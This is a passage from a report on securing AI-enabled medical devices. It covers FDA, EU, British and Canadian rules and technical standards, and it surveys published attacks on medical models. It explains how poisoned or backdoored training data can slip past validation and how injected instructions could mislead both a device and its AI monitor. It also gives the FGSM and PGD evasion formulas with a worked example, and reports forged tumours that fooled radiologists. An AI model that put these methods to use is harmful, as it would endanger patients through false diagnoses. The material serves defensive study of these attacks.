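- If the new model finds 177, it scores 88.5 percent and passes. With 200 cancers, chance alone typically moves the score by about two percentage points, so the company could not tell this loss from bad luck. The fixed minimum does limit the damage over several years, because a second loss of the same size would take the model to 87 percent. A plan that compared each version only with the previous one would lack that protection.
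- If they planted a backdoor, the model might find 180 cancers, exactly as before, because no test image contains the trigger.

The company then signs the new model file and sends it to every customer. The signature is genuine because the company did produce the tampered model. Monitoring might eventually show a general fall in the number of cancers found, but not a backdoor used on only a few women.

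The company could write stronger checks into its protocol. It could limit the share of images from any one hospital, or retrain the model 20 times, leaving out a different hospital each time, to see whether any hospital's images change the model's answers suspiciously. A company could probably afford this retraining for a mammography model, but a company that rents a foundation model could not do it.

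### Foundation models and the 2024 advisory committee

In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024, the FDA wrote that the datasets behind generative models are often so large that the models' developers typically cannot know everything in them. Device makers know even less, because they may struggle to get details of a supplier's data, training methods or architecture. The FDA compared this to buying off-the-shelf software, where the device manufacturer gives up control over the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety.

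A manufacturer that builds a device on a supplier's foundation model will find it hard to write a useful threat model. It can list a poisoned foundation model as a risk, but it has little basis for judging exploitability. It cannot inspect the training data, does not know who was able to alter it, and may not even have a copy of the model if the supplier runs it on its own servers.

Testing can't fully make up for the missing information. The FDA noted that users can type almost anything into a generative device and that a small change in wording can change the answer, so nobody can test every input. The agency concluded that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own product after release. It also thought a generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness from a predicate without generative AI. If it did, the device could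 not get 510(k) clearance on the basis of that predicate. If the device went through the De Novo route instead, the FDA could require monitoring.

Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device companies, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways.

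### Whether the FDA has already authorised a generative device

Sources conflict on whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI-enabled device. In September 2026, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet done so, which agrees with Mesko's count. But the consultancy Innolitics writes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that on 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared an UpDoc product that uses a large language model (K253281).

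The disagreement may be about definitions. Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, in which fixed rules determine the clinical result. In 2024, the FDA defined a generative AI-enabled device as one in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". The agency might not count a product as generative if its language model only handles the conversation, although neither source offers this explanation.

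For security, what the language model can affect matters more than the label. Fixed rules can stop a manipulated model from inventing a treatment, but they offer less protection if the model also turns a patient's words into the numbers that the rules use.

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has given a handful of generative tools breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review. They include features from Aidoc and a Radiology Partners subsidiary that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report.

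### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a proposal. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is seeking early input and is not setting expectations for future submissions. It also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an "action plan" in 2021, and the main guidance documents followed years after that.

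The FDA is considering a risk grid under which higher-risk functions would need more evidence. One axis is how independently a function acts, from offering information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low-risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high-risk even though the software only gives information.

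The grid covers part of the danger from an attack, since a wrong output does the same harm whether it is accidental or deliberate, and nobody is there to catch it if the device acts alone. But neither axis measures how easily an attacker could cause the wrong output. A program that summarises referral letters for a specialist could rank low on the grid, yet it is exposed to prompt injection because it reads text from many people outside the hospital. An insulin adviser that accepts only numbers from one sensor would rank much higher, though it is far less exposed.

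The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the general idea but argues that companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on the grid. It warns that manufacturers may design products around the category boundaries rather than the risk. This would matter for security if a company could avoid adversarial tests by describing its product as merely informative. The Chamber also objects to treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. The FDA is considering this because patients may be unable to judge whether an answer is reliable, a concern that would apply equally to an answer someone had tampered with.

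Before authorisation, the FDA might expect companies to test a device on benchmarks (standard sets of questions and cases) and then confirm the results in realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten benchmark elements, and a company would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. One of them, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", would test whether the device keeps to its intended task under adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off the subject. A device that refused too many legitimate requests would also do badly.

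This goes further than the January 2025 draft, whose minimum tests include no attack on the model. A tester could, for example, place an instruction in a referral letter and see whether the software's draft report changed. But an injection can succeed without pushing the device outside its scope. If the instruction made the software describe an abnormal breast as normal, the result would still look like an ordinary mammography report, and a company would catch the error only if it also checked whether the report was correct.

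Some of the other elements could also help. One covers dosing calculations and implausible values, which might expose crude injection of false data. Another covers robustness to rewording, reordered inputs and repeated runs. These are mostly ordinary variations, so a good score would not show that the device could resist an attacker searching for its weak points.

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), companies would set their own scoring rules and acceptance criteria before testing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is also asking whether independent organisations could run part of the assessment or maintain the test data. Shared tests would make devices easier to compare, though a supplier could train its model to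 pass a published test.

The FDA would want companies to test "the final user-facing device" as they intend to deploy it, "not the foundation model standing alone", according to wording quoted by Innolitics. This makes sense for security because the device combines a foundation model with the company's standing instructions, filters and connections to other data. A model that resists attacks in a chat window may fail when the company connects it to a hospital's document archive, where other people can add text. Filters can also make the device safer than the model alone.

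The configuration matters even more for agentic systems, which plan several steps and use other software to carry them out, because an injected instruction could make them take an action as well as write a wrong sentence. The benchmark element for these systems covers human checks before irreversible actions. These checks would help against an attack if the person could see what the system was about to do and why.

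### Changes made by the model's supplier

A test of the deployed configuration is valid only until the configuration changes. The device maker may rewrite the device's instructions or filters, but it will at least know about those changes. The supplier of the foundation model may also update the model, and the device could then respond differently to the same attack even if the device maker has changed nothing. A tampered update would be worse because it could reach every device built on that model.

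The FDA asks in the paper how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate advance notice of changes and "version pinning", where the supplier keeps providing one fixed version. Pinning gives the device maker time to test a new version before patients use it, but suppliers eventually retire old models. Pinning also depends on the supplier keeping its word, or on the device maker being able to detect that it hasn't. In 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change. Such a test could catch a broad change in behaviour, but probably not a new backdoor.

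PCCPs are poorly suited to these changes. Hall Render points out that a plan covers modifications the manufacturer can specify in advance, while generative systems may change in ways that are hard to specify. A device maker can commit to retraining its own model by a certain method, but it cannot promise how a supplier will retrain a model. It could instead commit to repeating the premarket tests after each change and rejecting any version that does worse. The FDA is considering this use of the original results as a baseline, but it has not decided which changes would need its authorisation and which a company could just document.

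### Master files for foundation models

Foundation model suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret, so the FDA asks whether they might submit the information in a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The FDA would keep the file confidential, and device makers could refer to it in their submissions with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the idea to an arrangement for drugs in which the maker of a gel capsule tells the FDA what is in it without telling the drug company.

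According to Hall Render, a file could cover the origin of the training data, known failures, safety filters, commitments about updates and the availability of audit logs. Audit logs could help investigators reconstruct an attack, and information about data sources would let a reviewer ask who had been able to alter them. But a file could not prove that the data were clean, because if developers cannot know everything in their own datasets, even an honest supplier could not promise that nobody had poisoned them.

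Because the file is confidential, the device maker might also never see it and so could not use it in its threat model, even though the maker remains responsible for showing that its product is safe. The FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. A supplier that sells mostly to other industries may see little reason to take part.

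### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after it

The paper's most consequential idea for security is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before authorisation if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely afterwards. Companies might periodically repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, which would also lower costs for companies like those it advises. It argues that a premarket study examines one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This argument also applies to some extent to attacks. New ways of manipulating language models appear constantly, and testing before release cannot include those discovered later. Repeated adversarial testing could also show that a supplier's update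 had weakened a defence.

Reviewing a sample of outputs catches common errors much more reliably than rare, deliberate ones. If a device produces 100,000 reports a year, clinicians check 1,000 of them at random, and an attacker alters 20, the sample has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one altered report. The reviewer would still have to recognise it as wrong. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring. These systems could check every report, but Hall Render notes that the FDA recognises they would need evaluation too. If the monitoring system reads the same referral letter as the device, an instruction hidden in the letter might mislead both.

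Monitoring also finds an attack only after the device has given someone a wrong answer. There seems to be little reason for the FDA to accept less premarket evidence on attacks that a company can already test for, such as known forms of prompt injection. Monitoring is easier to justify where no premarket test exists or where the supplier may change the model later.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely differing advice. In an earlier FDA consultation on the real-world performance of AI devices, patients called for stronger reporting after release, while device companies wanted the agency to use its existing rules, MedTech Dive reported. If companies took the same position on generative devices, the FDA could end up with less evidence before release and no firm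 duty to collect more afterwards.

The FDA may not let companies fill gaps in premarket evidence with data collected after a device is on the market. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this in earlier guidance but has, in her experience, been reluctant to allow it. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Meanwhile, the FDA has admitted some generative products to a pilot programme, TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

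## Requirements in Europe, Britain and Canada, and in technical standards

Most manufacturers sell the same device in several countries, so the strictest regulator can influence the device sold in all of them. The European Union has the strictest text on attacks against AI models. Its AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, names data poisoning and adversarial inputs in a binding article, while Section 524B, the US law on device cybersecurity, mentions neither. But the EU requirements will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and EU lawmakers are considering a proposal that could remove them before then.

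### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI-enabled devices that need an outside assessment under European device law, as mammography software would. A notified body, often a private company, carries out the assessment. National authorities designate these bodies to check products before sale.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists the following AI-specific threats:

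- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components used in training
- adversarial examples or model evasion
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Manufacturers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these threats. For the mammography company, detection could mean searching the model for backdoors, and resolving an attack could mean retraining without the bad images. The mention of pretrained components is useful because the FDA's cybersecurity guidance is unclear on whether a pretrained model belongs in a software bill of materials.

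All of this applies only "where appropriate". The Commission's plain-language summary of the article omits those words, but the summary is not binding. The manufacturer first decides what is appropriate, and the notified body can challenge that decision. A company that collected every image in one clinic under its own control might justify light measures against poisoning, but this would be much harder for a company with images from 20 hospitals. For evasion, a company might argue that hospital networks already keep attackers away from the images, whereas the FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the network.

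The paragraph opens with a broader duty to make high-risk systems resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This could cover false data injection, which fits the list of AI-specific threats poorly because it can work without any model error. It is less clear whether the duty covers insiders. A hospital employee who poisons images has permission to send images, though not false ones, and a clinic that alters its own scans to support a fraudulent bill is an authorised user. For insiders, a notified body could instead rely on the list of AI-specific threats, which does not depend on who the attacker is.

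Article 15 does not specify a test, an attack or a pass mark. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but this requirement does not mention cybersecurity, the heading under which the article covers adversarial inputs. Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to such inputs as a kind of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) compares the legal terms with the research and identifies shortcomings in the article. Nolte and colleagues hope the analysis will help people write standards and benchmarks under it.

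Article 13 of the EU AI Act may do more to make test results visible, because it requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the manufacturer tested the system. A hospital could then see what a company claims, although two companies could still report results from tests that aren't comparable.

### When the duties begin, and how they fit with device law

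The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products were originally due to start on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, moved the date to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

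A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model after it without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The recital (explanatory passage) that sets out this rule does not mention retraining. A company could therefore argue that new training images leave the design of its mammography software unchanged, and retrain the software without taking on the new duties.

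Until August 2028, notified bodies have to rely on the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR). The MDR requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop them working as intended. It does not mention AI. A notified body can still ask about poisoned training data as part of general risk management, but the MDR has no list of attacks for it to cite.

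After that date, the AI Act and the MDR should apply together, and a manufacturer can cover both in one assessment and one set of documents. The Act would also help device makers get information from the suppliers of their models, a problem the FDA has so far only discussed. Under the amended Article 25, a supplier must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the manufacturer needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless they offer a general-purpose AI model. The mammography company would therefore have a right to information from a foundation model supplier, but not from the publisher of a free pretrained image classifier.

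The amending law also allows the Commission to narrow these duties. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip parts of the AI Act because the law for their product already gives equal or better protection. It can limit Articles 15 and 25, among other provisions. The Commission would have difficulty justifying an exemption from the list of attacks on the basis of the current MDR. The amending law describes the AI Act as complementing product law by addressing AI-specific risks, including "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties".

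High-risk AI systems that meet the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on connected products, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the MDR, so this shortcut is of little use to device makers.

### The proposal to move devices out of the main AI rules

The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists, Section A and Section B. Products covered by a Section A law, such as the MDR, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products covered by a Section B law, most of the Act does not apply directly, and lawmakers are supposed to write corresponding requirements into that law.

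According to the industry group MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the European Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into product law during the 2026 negotiations, but the Council, which represents the member states, succeeded in keeping parallel duties for medical devices. Only machinery moved to Section B. The revision of the MDR has reopened the question. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would move medical devices to Section B, which Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls a "disruptive shift". The Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The revision was not yet law in early December 2026.

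Manufacturers object to following two overlapping laws, and it makes sense to put requirements that device assessors will have to apply in the device rules. Health Action International, a health campaign group, wrote *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) to oppose the Parliament's earlier attempt. It argues that devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations", and that copying the requirements into device law would not close the gap.

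For attacks on models, the effect of the move depends on whether lawmakers carry over the list in Article 15 and when the replacement takes effect. When they moved machinery, they told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law and have them apply by 2 August 2028, to avoid a gap. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer part of the campaigners' objection. Without one, Europe could lose the postponed duty before a specific replacement applies.

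### Canada, Britain and the shared principles

Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) covers devices that use machine learning for any part of their medical purpose. Health Canada asks manufacturers about the data they used to train and test a model, mainly so that reviewers can judge the data's quality and whether it represents the patients who will use the device. This information would also help a reviewer concerned about poisoning, because it shows where the images came from and who labelled them.

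Health Canada covers security in a separate document, *Pre-market Requirements for Medical Device Cybersecurity*, which applies to devices generally. It recommends that manufacturers show they can "monitor, prevent, and respond to post-market cybersecurity events", but gives no guidance on how to do so after release. A mammography company could follow both documents while treating its training images as a data quality issue and its network as a security issue. Poisoned training data is both a quality and a security problem, so the company needs to make that connection itself.

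The main text on the subject from Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), is *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, ten principles it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021. Under the second principle, developers should use robust cybersecurity practices and a design process that can ensure "data authenticity and integrity". They should also keep test data independent of training data and control the risks of retraining. The principles do not mention poisoning, adversarial inputs or backdoors. Like the hashes the FDA suggests, checks of authenticity and integrity would miss a false label from an approved hospital.

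The British government addresses these attacks more specifically outside device regulation, in a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI published in January 2025. The code identifies data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but the MHRA does not enforce it. European rules may affect British patients more, because Britain accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark.

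The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators coordinate their rules, adopted its own ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents* (Al-Faruque and Mezher, 2025) describes them as "practically identical" to the 2021 set. The forum cannot bind manufacturers, but its members often build its documents into their own guidance. Agreement on general principles makes it easier to sell one device in several countries, but the principles do not specify what engineers should test. A longer IMDRF draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), links the principles to stages in a device's life and adds examples of evaluation metrics and labelling.

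### Standards that engineers can work from

Laws and principles leave most of the technical detail to standards. These are usually voluntary, but the FDA can formally recognise all or part of one. A manufacturer may then declare that it conforms to the standard and submit less supporting evidence on the points the standard covers. In Europe, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially referenced, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

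**AAMI SW96** is a general standard on managing security risks, published in 2023 by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body. An engineer following it lists what needs protection, which for mammography software should include the training images, labels and model file as well as the servers. The engineer then identifies threats and weaknesses, evaluates the risks, chooses controls and checks what risk remains. This work continues after release, and any security risk that could injure a patient also goes into the safety analysis. The FDA recognises SW96, but a company could apply it without testing any attacks on its model.

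**AAMI CR515:2025** applies threat modelling to devices that use machine learning. In threat modelling, an engineer draws the system, marks each point where data or software passes from one party to another, and lists what an attacker could change there. In a training pipeline, those points would include a hospital's upload of images, a contractor's return of labels and the download of a pretrained model. CR515 is a consensus report, which is less formal than a full standard, and it is unclear whether the FDA has recognised it.

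**AAMI CR34971**, which also exists as a joint British and American document, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the safety risks of medical devices. An engineer using it traces how a hazard could lead to harm, estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be, and reduces the risk. The 34971 document adds questions about topics such as data management, bias, data security, users trusting the system too much, and systems that change after release. The FDA recognises the document and directs manufacturers to it in the January 2025 draft. The FDA considers the likelihood of deliberate attacks impossible to estimate from past data, so for these the engineer has to combine 34971 with a security method such as SW96.

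**NIST AI 100-2**, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. The 2025 edition covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models, and adds prompt injection and supply-chain attacks for generative ones. It classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, can control and knows, and by the stage at which they act. An engineer could use these categories to write a precise test description, such as "an attacker who can change the image but not the training data, and who has a full copy of the model". This would make different companies' results easier to compare. The taxonomy is not a consensus standard of the kind the FDA recognises, and it sets no test procedure or acceptable result.

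An engineer could use the four documents to identify and describe an attack and record how the company dealt with it, but would still have to decide how hard to attack the model and what accuracy was good enough. The table compares each authority's main texts.

| Authority and text | Attacks named | Legal force | Tests specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act, Article 15 | Data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks | Binding on medical devices from 2 August 2028, unless lawmakers change it first | None |
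| EU, Medical Device Regulation | Unauthorised access, in general terms | Binding now | Verification and validation, with no specified attack on a model |
| Health Canada, machine-learning and cybersecurity guidance | Cybersecurity events in general | Guidance | General security testing |
| MHRA and IMDRF, ten principles | None | Voluntary | Independent test data, but no security test |
| NIST, AI 100-2 | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks, prompt injection, supply-chain attacks | Voluntary | None |

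## Experiments with manipulated inputs

None of these laws, guidance documents or standards specifies which attacks a company should test its model against, so researchers have devised their own. They have mostly attacked models that they trained themselves or rented from a general AI company, and altered inputs caused errors in nearly all of them. Whether an attacker could do the same to a device in a hospital depends on what the attacker can access, what happens to the image before it reaches the model, and who else looks at the image.

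### How an evasion attack is computed

A model f turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a mammogram, into a prediction. During training, software measures the model's error with a loss function L, which is large when the prediction is far from the correct label y, and adjusts the parameters to make the loss smaller. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for a change d to the image that makes the loss as large as possible:

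maximise L(f(x + d), y), where d changes no pixel by more than e

The attacker sets the limit e low enough that a person will not notice the change.

There are far too many possible changes to try them all, so the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss. For each pixel, the gradient gives how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method uses this information once. It moves every pixel by the full amount e, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

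x′ = x + e · sign(gradient of L at x)

The gradient is only accurate close to the original image, so a single large step may miss the best change. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size a and recalculates the gradient each time. After each step, it pulls back any pixel that has moved more than e from its original value:

x(t+1) = clip[x(t) + a · sign(gradient of L at x(t))]

This repeated form is the most common attack when there is a limit on each value, according to *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*.

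A simple linear model shows why tiny changes to an image can matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of a mammogram's 50,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.005 or −0.005, then adds the results and a constant to get a score s. It converts the score to a probability of cancer, 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A mammogram with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88.

The attacker sets e at 0.01, darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.00005, so together the 50,000 changes lower it by 0.01 × 50,000 × 0.005 = 2.5. The score falls to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. If the software flags images above a probability of 0.5, it no longer flags this one, although no pixel has changed by more than 1 percent of the scale.

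Random noise of the same size, with each pixel moved up or down by 0.01, would typically shift the score by about 0.011, about 220 times less than the attack, because most of the effects would cancel. A model can therefore work well on grainy images from an old scanner and still fail under attack, so testing with ordinary noise is a poor substitute for testing adversarial robustness.

Medical models are not linear overall, but many of their components are piecewise linear. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers generally think this makes the models vulnerable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites experiments that limited changes to 0.004 on a scale of 0 to 1, about one step in an image with 256 shades of grey. These changes cut accuracy to 25.6 percent for CT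 scans, 23.9 percent for mammograms and 6.4 percent for MRI.

### Attackers who lack the model's parameters

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate the gradient exactly, in what researchers call a white-box attack. An employee or someone who had stolen the model file could carry one out. Other attackers have to use a black-box attack, in which they either send the model many inputs and study its outputs or attack a similar model of their own.

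An attacker can estimate the gradient by querying the model with slightly altered images and comparing the outputs. This can take hundreds of thousands of queries, as *FP-ZOO* notes in its survey of such methods. A hospital would probably notice that many submissions, but an attacker with their own installation of the software could run them in private.

*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) tested attacks that change one or a few pixels per image. There are about 842 billion ways to change one pixel in a small colour image, so the researchers used a search method modelled on natural selection, which needs far fewer queries than trying every change. In each round, the program made 100 altered images, kept those that moved the model's confidence furthest in the desired direction, and combined them to make the next 100, for at most 100 rounds. The attack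 needs the model's confidence scores but not its parameters. It turned most of the medical images tested into adversarial ones, but results for one-pixel attacks vary a lot. In an earlier experiment on lung scans cited by *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, the one-pixel method reduced accuracy by only 2–3 percent, compared with 36 percent for the single-step gradient method.

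Query attacks also work on models that outline a structure rather than name a disease. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, a limited number of queries reduced the overlap between the model's outline of a nodule and the correct outline from 0.76 to 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. A doctor relying on the model's outline could misjudge the nodule's size or position. The paper's term for the set-up, "oracle-assisted", suggests that the attack had help a real attacker might lack.

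An attacker can avoid querying the target model by training a substitute model for the same task and using it to compute the adversarial input. Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical models may be especially vulnerable to this, since developers usually start from one of a few public pretrained models and often publish their designs.

### The first medical experiments

Finlayson and colleagues built three models that imitated well-known medical AI systems. One detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, another collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the third melanoma in skin photographs. They attacked each model with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, with a limit of 0.02 on the size of the changes to the image. For the black-box version, they computed the changes on a separately trained model of the same design.

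They also tried adversarial patches, which are visible but work on any image. A program designs the patch by averaging over many images, positions and angles. As a control, they pasted patches made from the ordinary images of the disease (or of healthy tissue) that the model had classified with the most confidence. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
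| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible change, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, attacker has a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, attacker has a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would give about 50 percent accuracy on a balanced set of images, so the attacks reversed the models' answers rather than making them random. The models also gave their wrong answers with extremely high confidence, averaging 100 percent under the white-box attack. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a human reader would have missed all of these errors. The black-box results probably overstate somewhat how well a real attack would work, because someone attacking a commercial product would have to find out or guess its design.

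*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a model that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular rhythms in single-lead heart recordings. These recordings track the voltage between two points on the body, as a smartwatch does. The usual gradient attack left square steps in the trace that no heart would produce, and clinicians picked out 95 percent of the altered recordings when they saw them beside the originals. Han and colleagues therefore smoothed the change by averaging it over neighbouring points in time. Clinicians then picked out only 62 percent, where guessing would give 50.

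The smooth attack changed the model's answer on 74 percent of the recordings it had originally read correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged that, on average, only 1.4 percent belonged to a different diagnostic class. Han and colleagues also added fresh random noise to one altered recording 1,000 times, smoothing the result each time, and the model still got all 1,000 versions wrong.

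In a similar check in *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists gave altered recordings the same readings as the originals. They thought instrument noise might have caused the small irregularities. They probably also paid little attention to the altered parts, since doctors judge rhythm mostly from the intervals between peaks and the changes were mainly in the troughs.

### Forged tumours in CT scans

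In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) altered the visible content of lung scans with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of models in which one learns to produce fake images and the other to spot them, until the fakes are convincing. Their software cut a small cube out of a scan, used the GAN to fill the centre with either a tumour or healthy tissue, and pasted the cube back.

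Three radiologists then read 80 complete scans without knowing that any were fake. The scans included 30 with inserted tumours and 30 with real tumours removed. The radiologists reported cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of the first group and missed it in 81 of their 90 readings of the second. Only one of them mentioned anything odd, some noise near one removed tumour. A lung cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition did about as badly. It reported cancer in all 30 patients with inserted tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours were gone. (The paper's introduction puts the model's error rate at 100 percent, which does not match its own table.)

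Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. After the warning, the attack's success rate for inserted tumours fell to between 60 and 70 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The warning helped much less with removed tumours, where the attack still succeeded about 87 to 90 percent of the time. A cruder forgery, in which the software pasted in pictures of real tumours, did not work. One of the radiologists identified all ten fakes because the tumours did not fit the surrounding anatomy and the grain of the image was wrong.

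The CT experiment tests something different from what Finlayson and Han tested. Their invisible changes exploit a flaw in the model, and a perfectly robust model would not be affected by them. An image with a forged tumour looks like cancer, so even a perfect model should report cancer. Adversarial training against tiny pixel changes would not address this. A manufacturer has to show that the device can detect whether the image is the one the scanner produced.

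### Altered mammograms, one model and five radiologists

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues applied a similar forgery to mammograms. They collected 4,346 images from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They used 80 percent of the data to train a detection model, 10 percent to tune it and 10 percent to test it. They also trained two GAN-based generators, one to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and the other to remove it from abnormal ones.

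The detection model correctly classified 44 of the 74 cancer images in the test set and 319 of the 364 normal ones. Zhou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model classified the original image correctly and the fake incorrectly. Removing cancer from the image fooled the model in 42 of 44 cases (95.5 percent), and inserting it did so in 209 of 319 (65.5 percent). Overall, the attacks succeeded in 251 of 363 cases (69.1 percent).

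The first figure is more worrying for patients because a false all-clear can delay treatment. But the model already missed 40 percent of the original cancer images, so it may have been relatively easy to push its scores for the rest below the threshold. The attack might have failed more often against a better model.

Five breast radiologists then looked at a mixture of real and fake images and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They did not have to diagnose anything. In a training session, they then viewed 100 real images beside their fake versions, with a third image showing the difference, and afterward repeated the task with new images. The table shows how often each radiologist was right.

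| Reader (experience) | Fakes spotted, before training | Real images recognised, before | Fakes spotted, after training | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The radiologists spotted between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes before training, and experience did not predict who would do well. Training clearly helped only Reader 3. Reader 2 spotted more fakes afterwards but also rejected about half of the real mammograms, and Reader 5 got worse at finding fakes.

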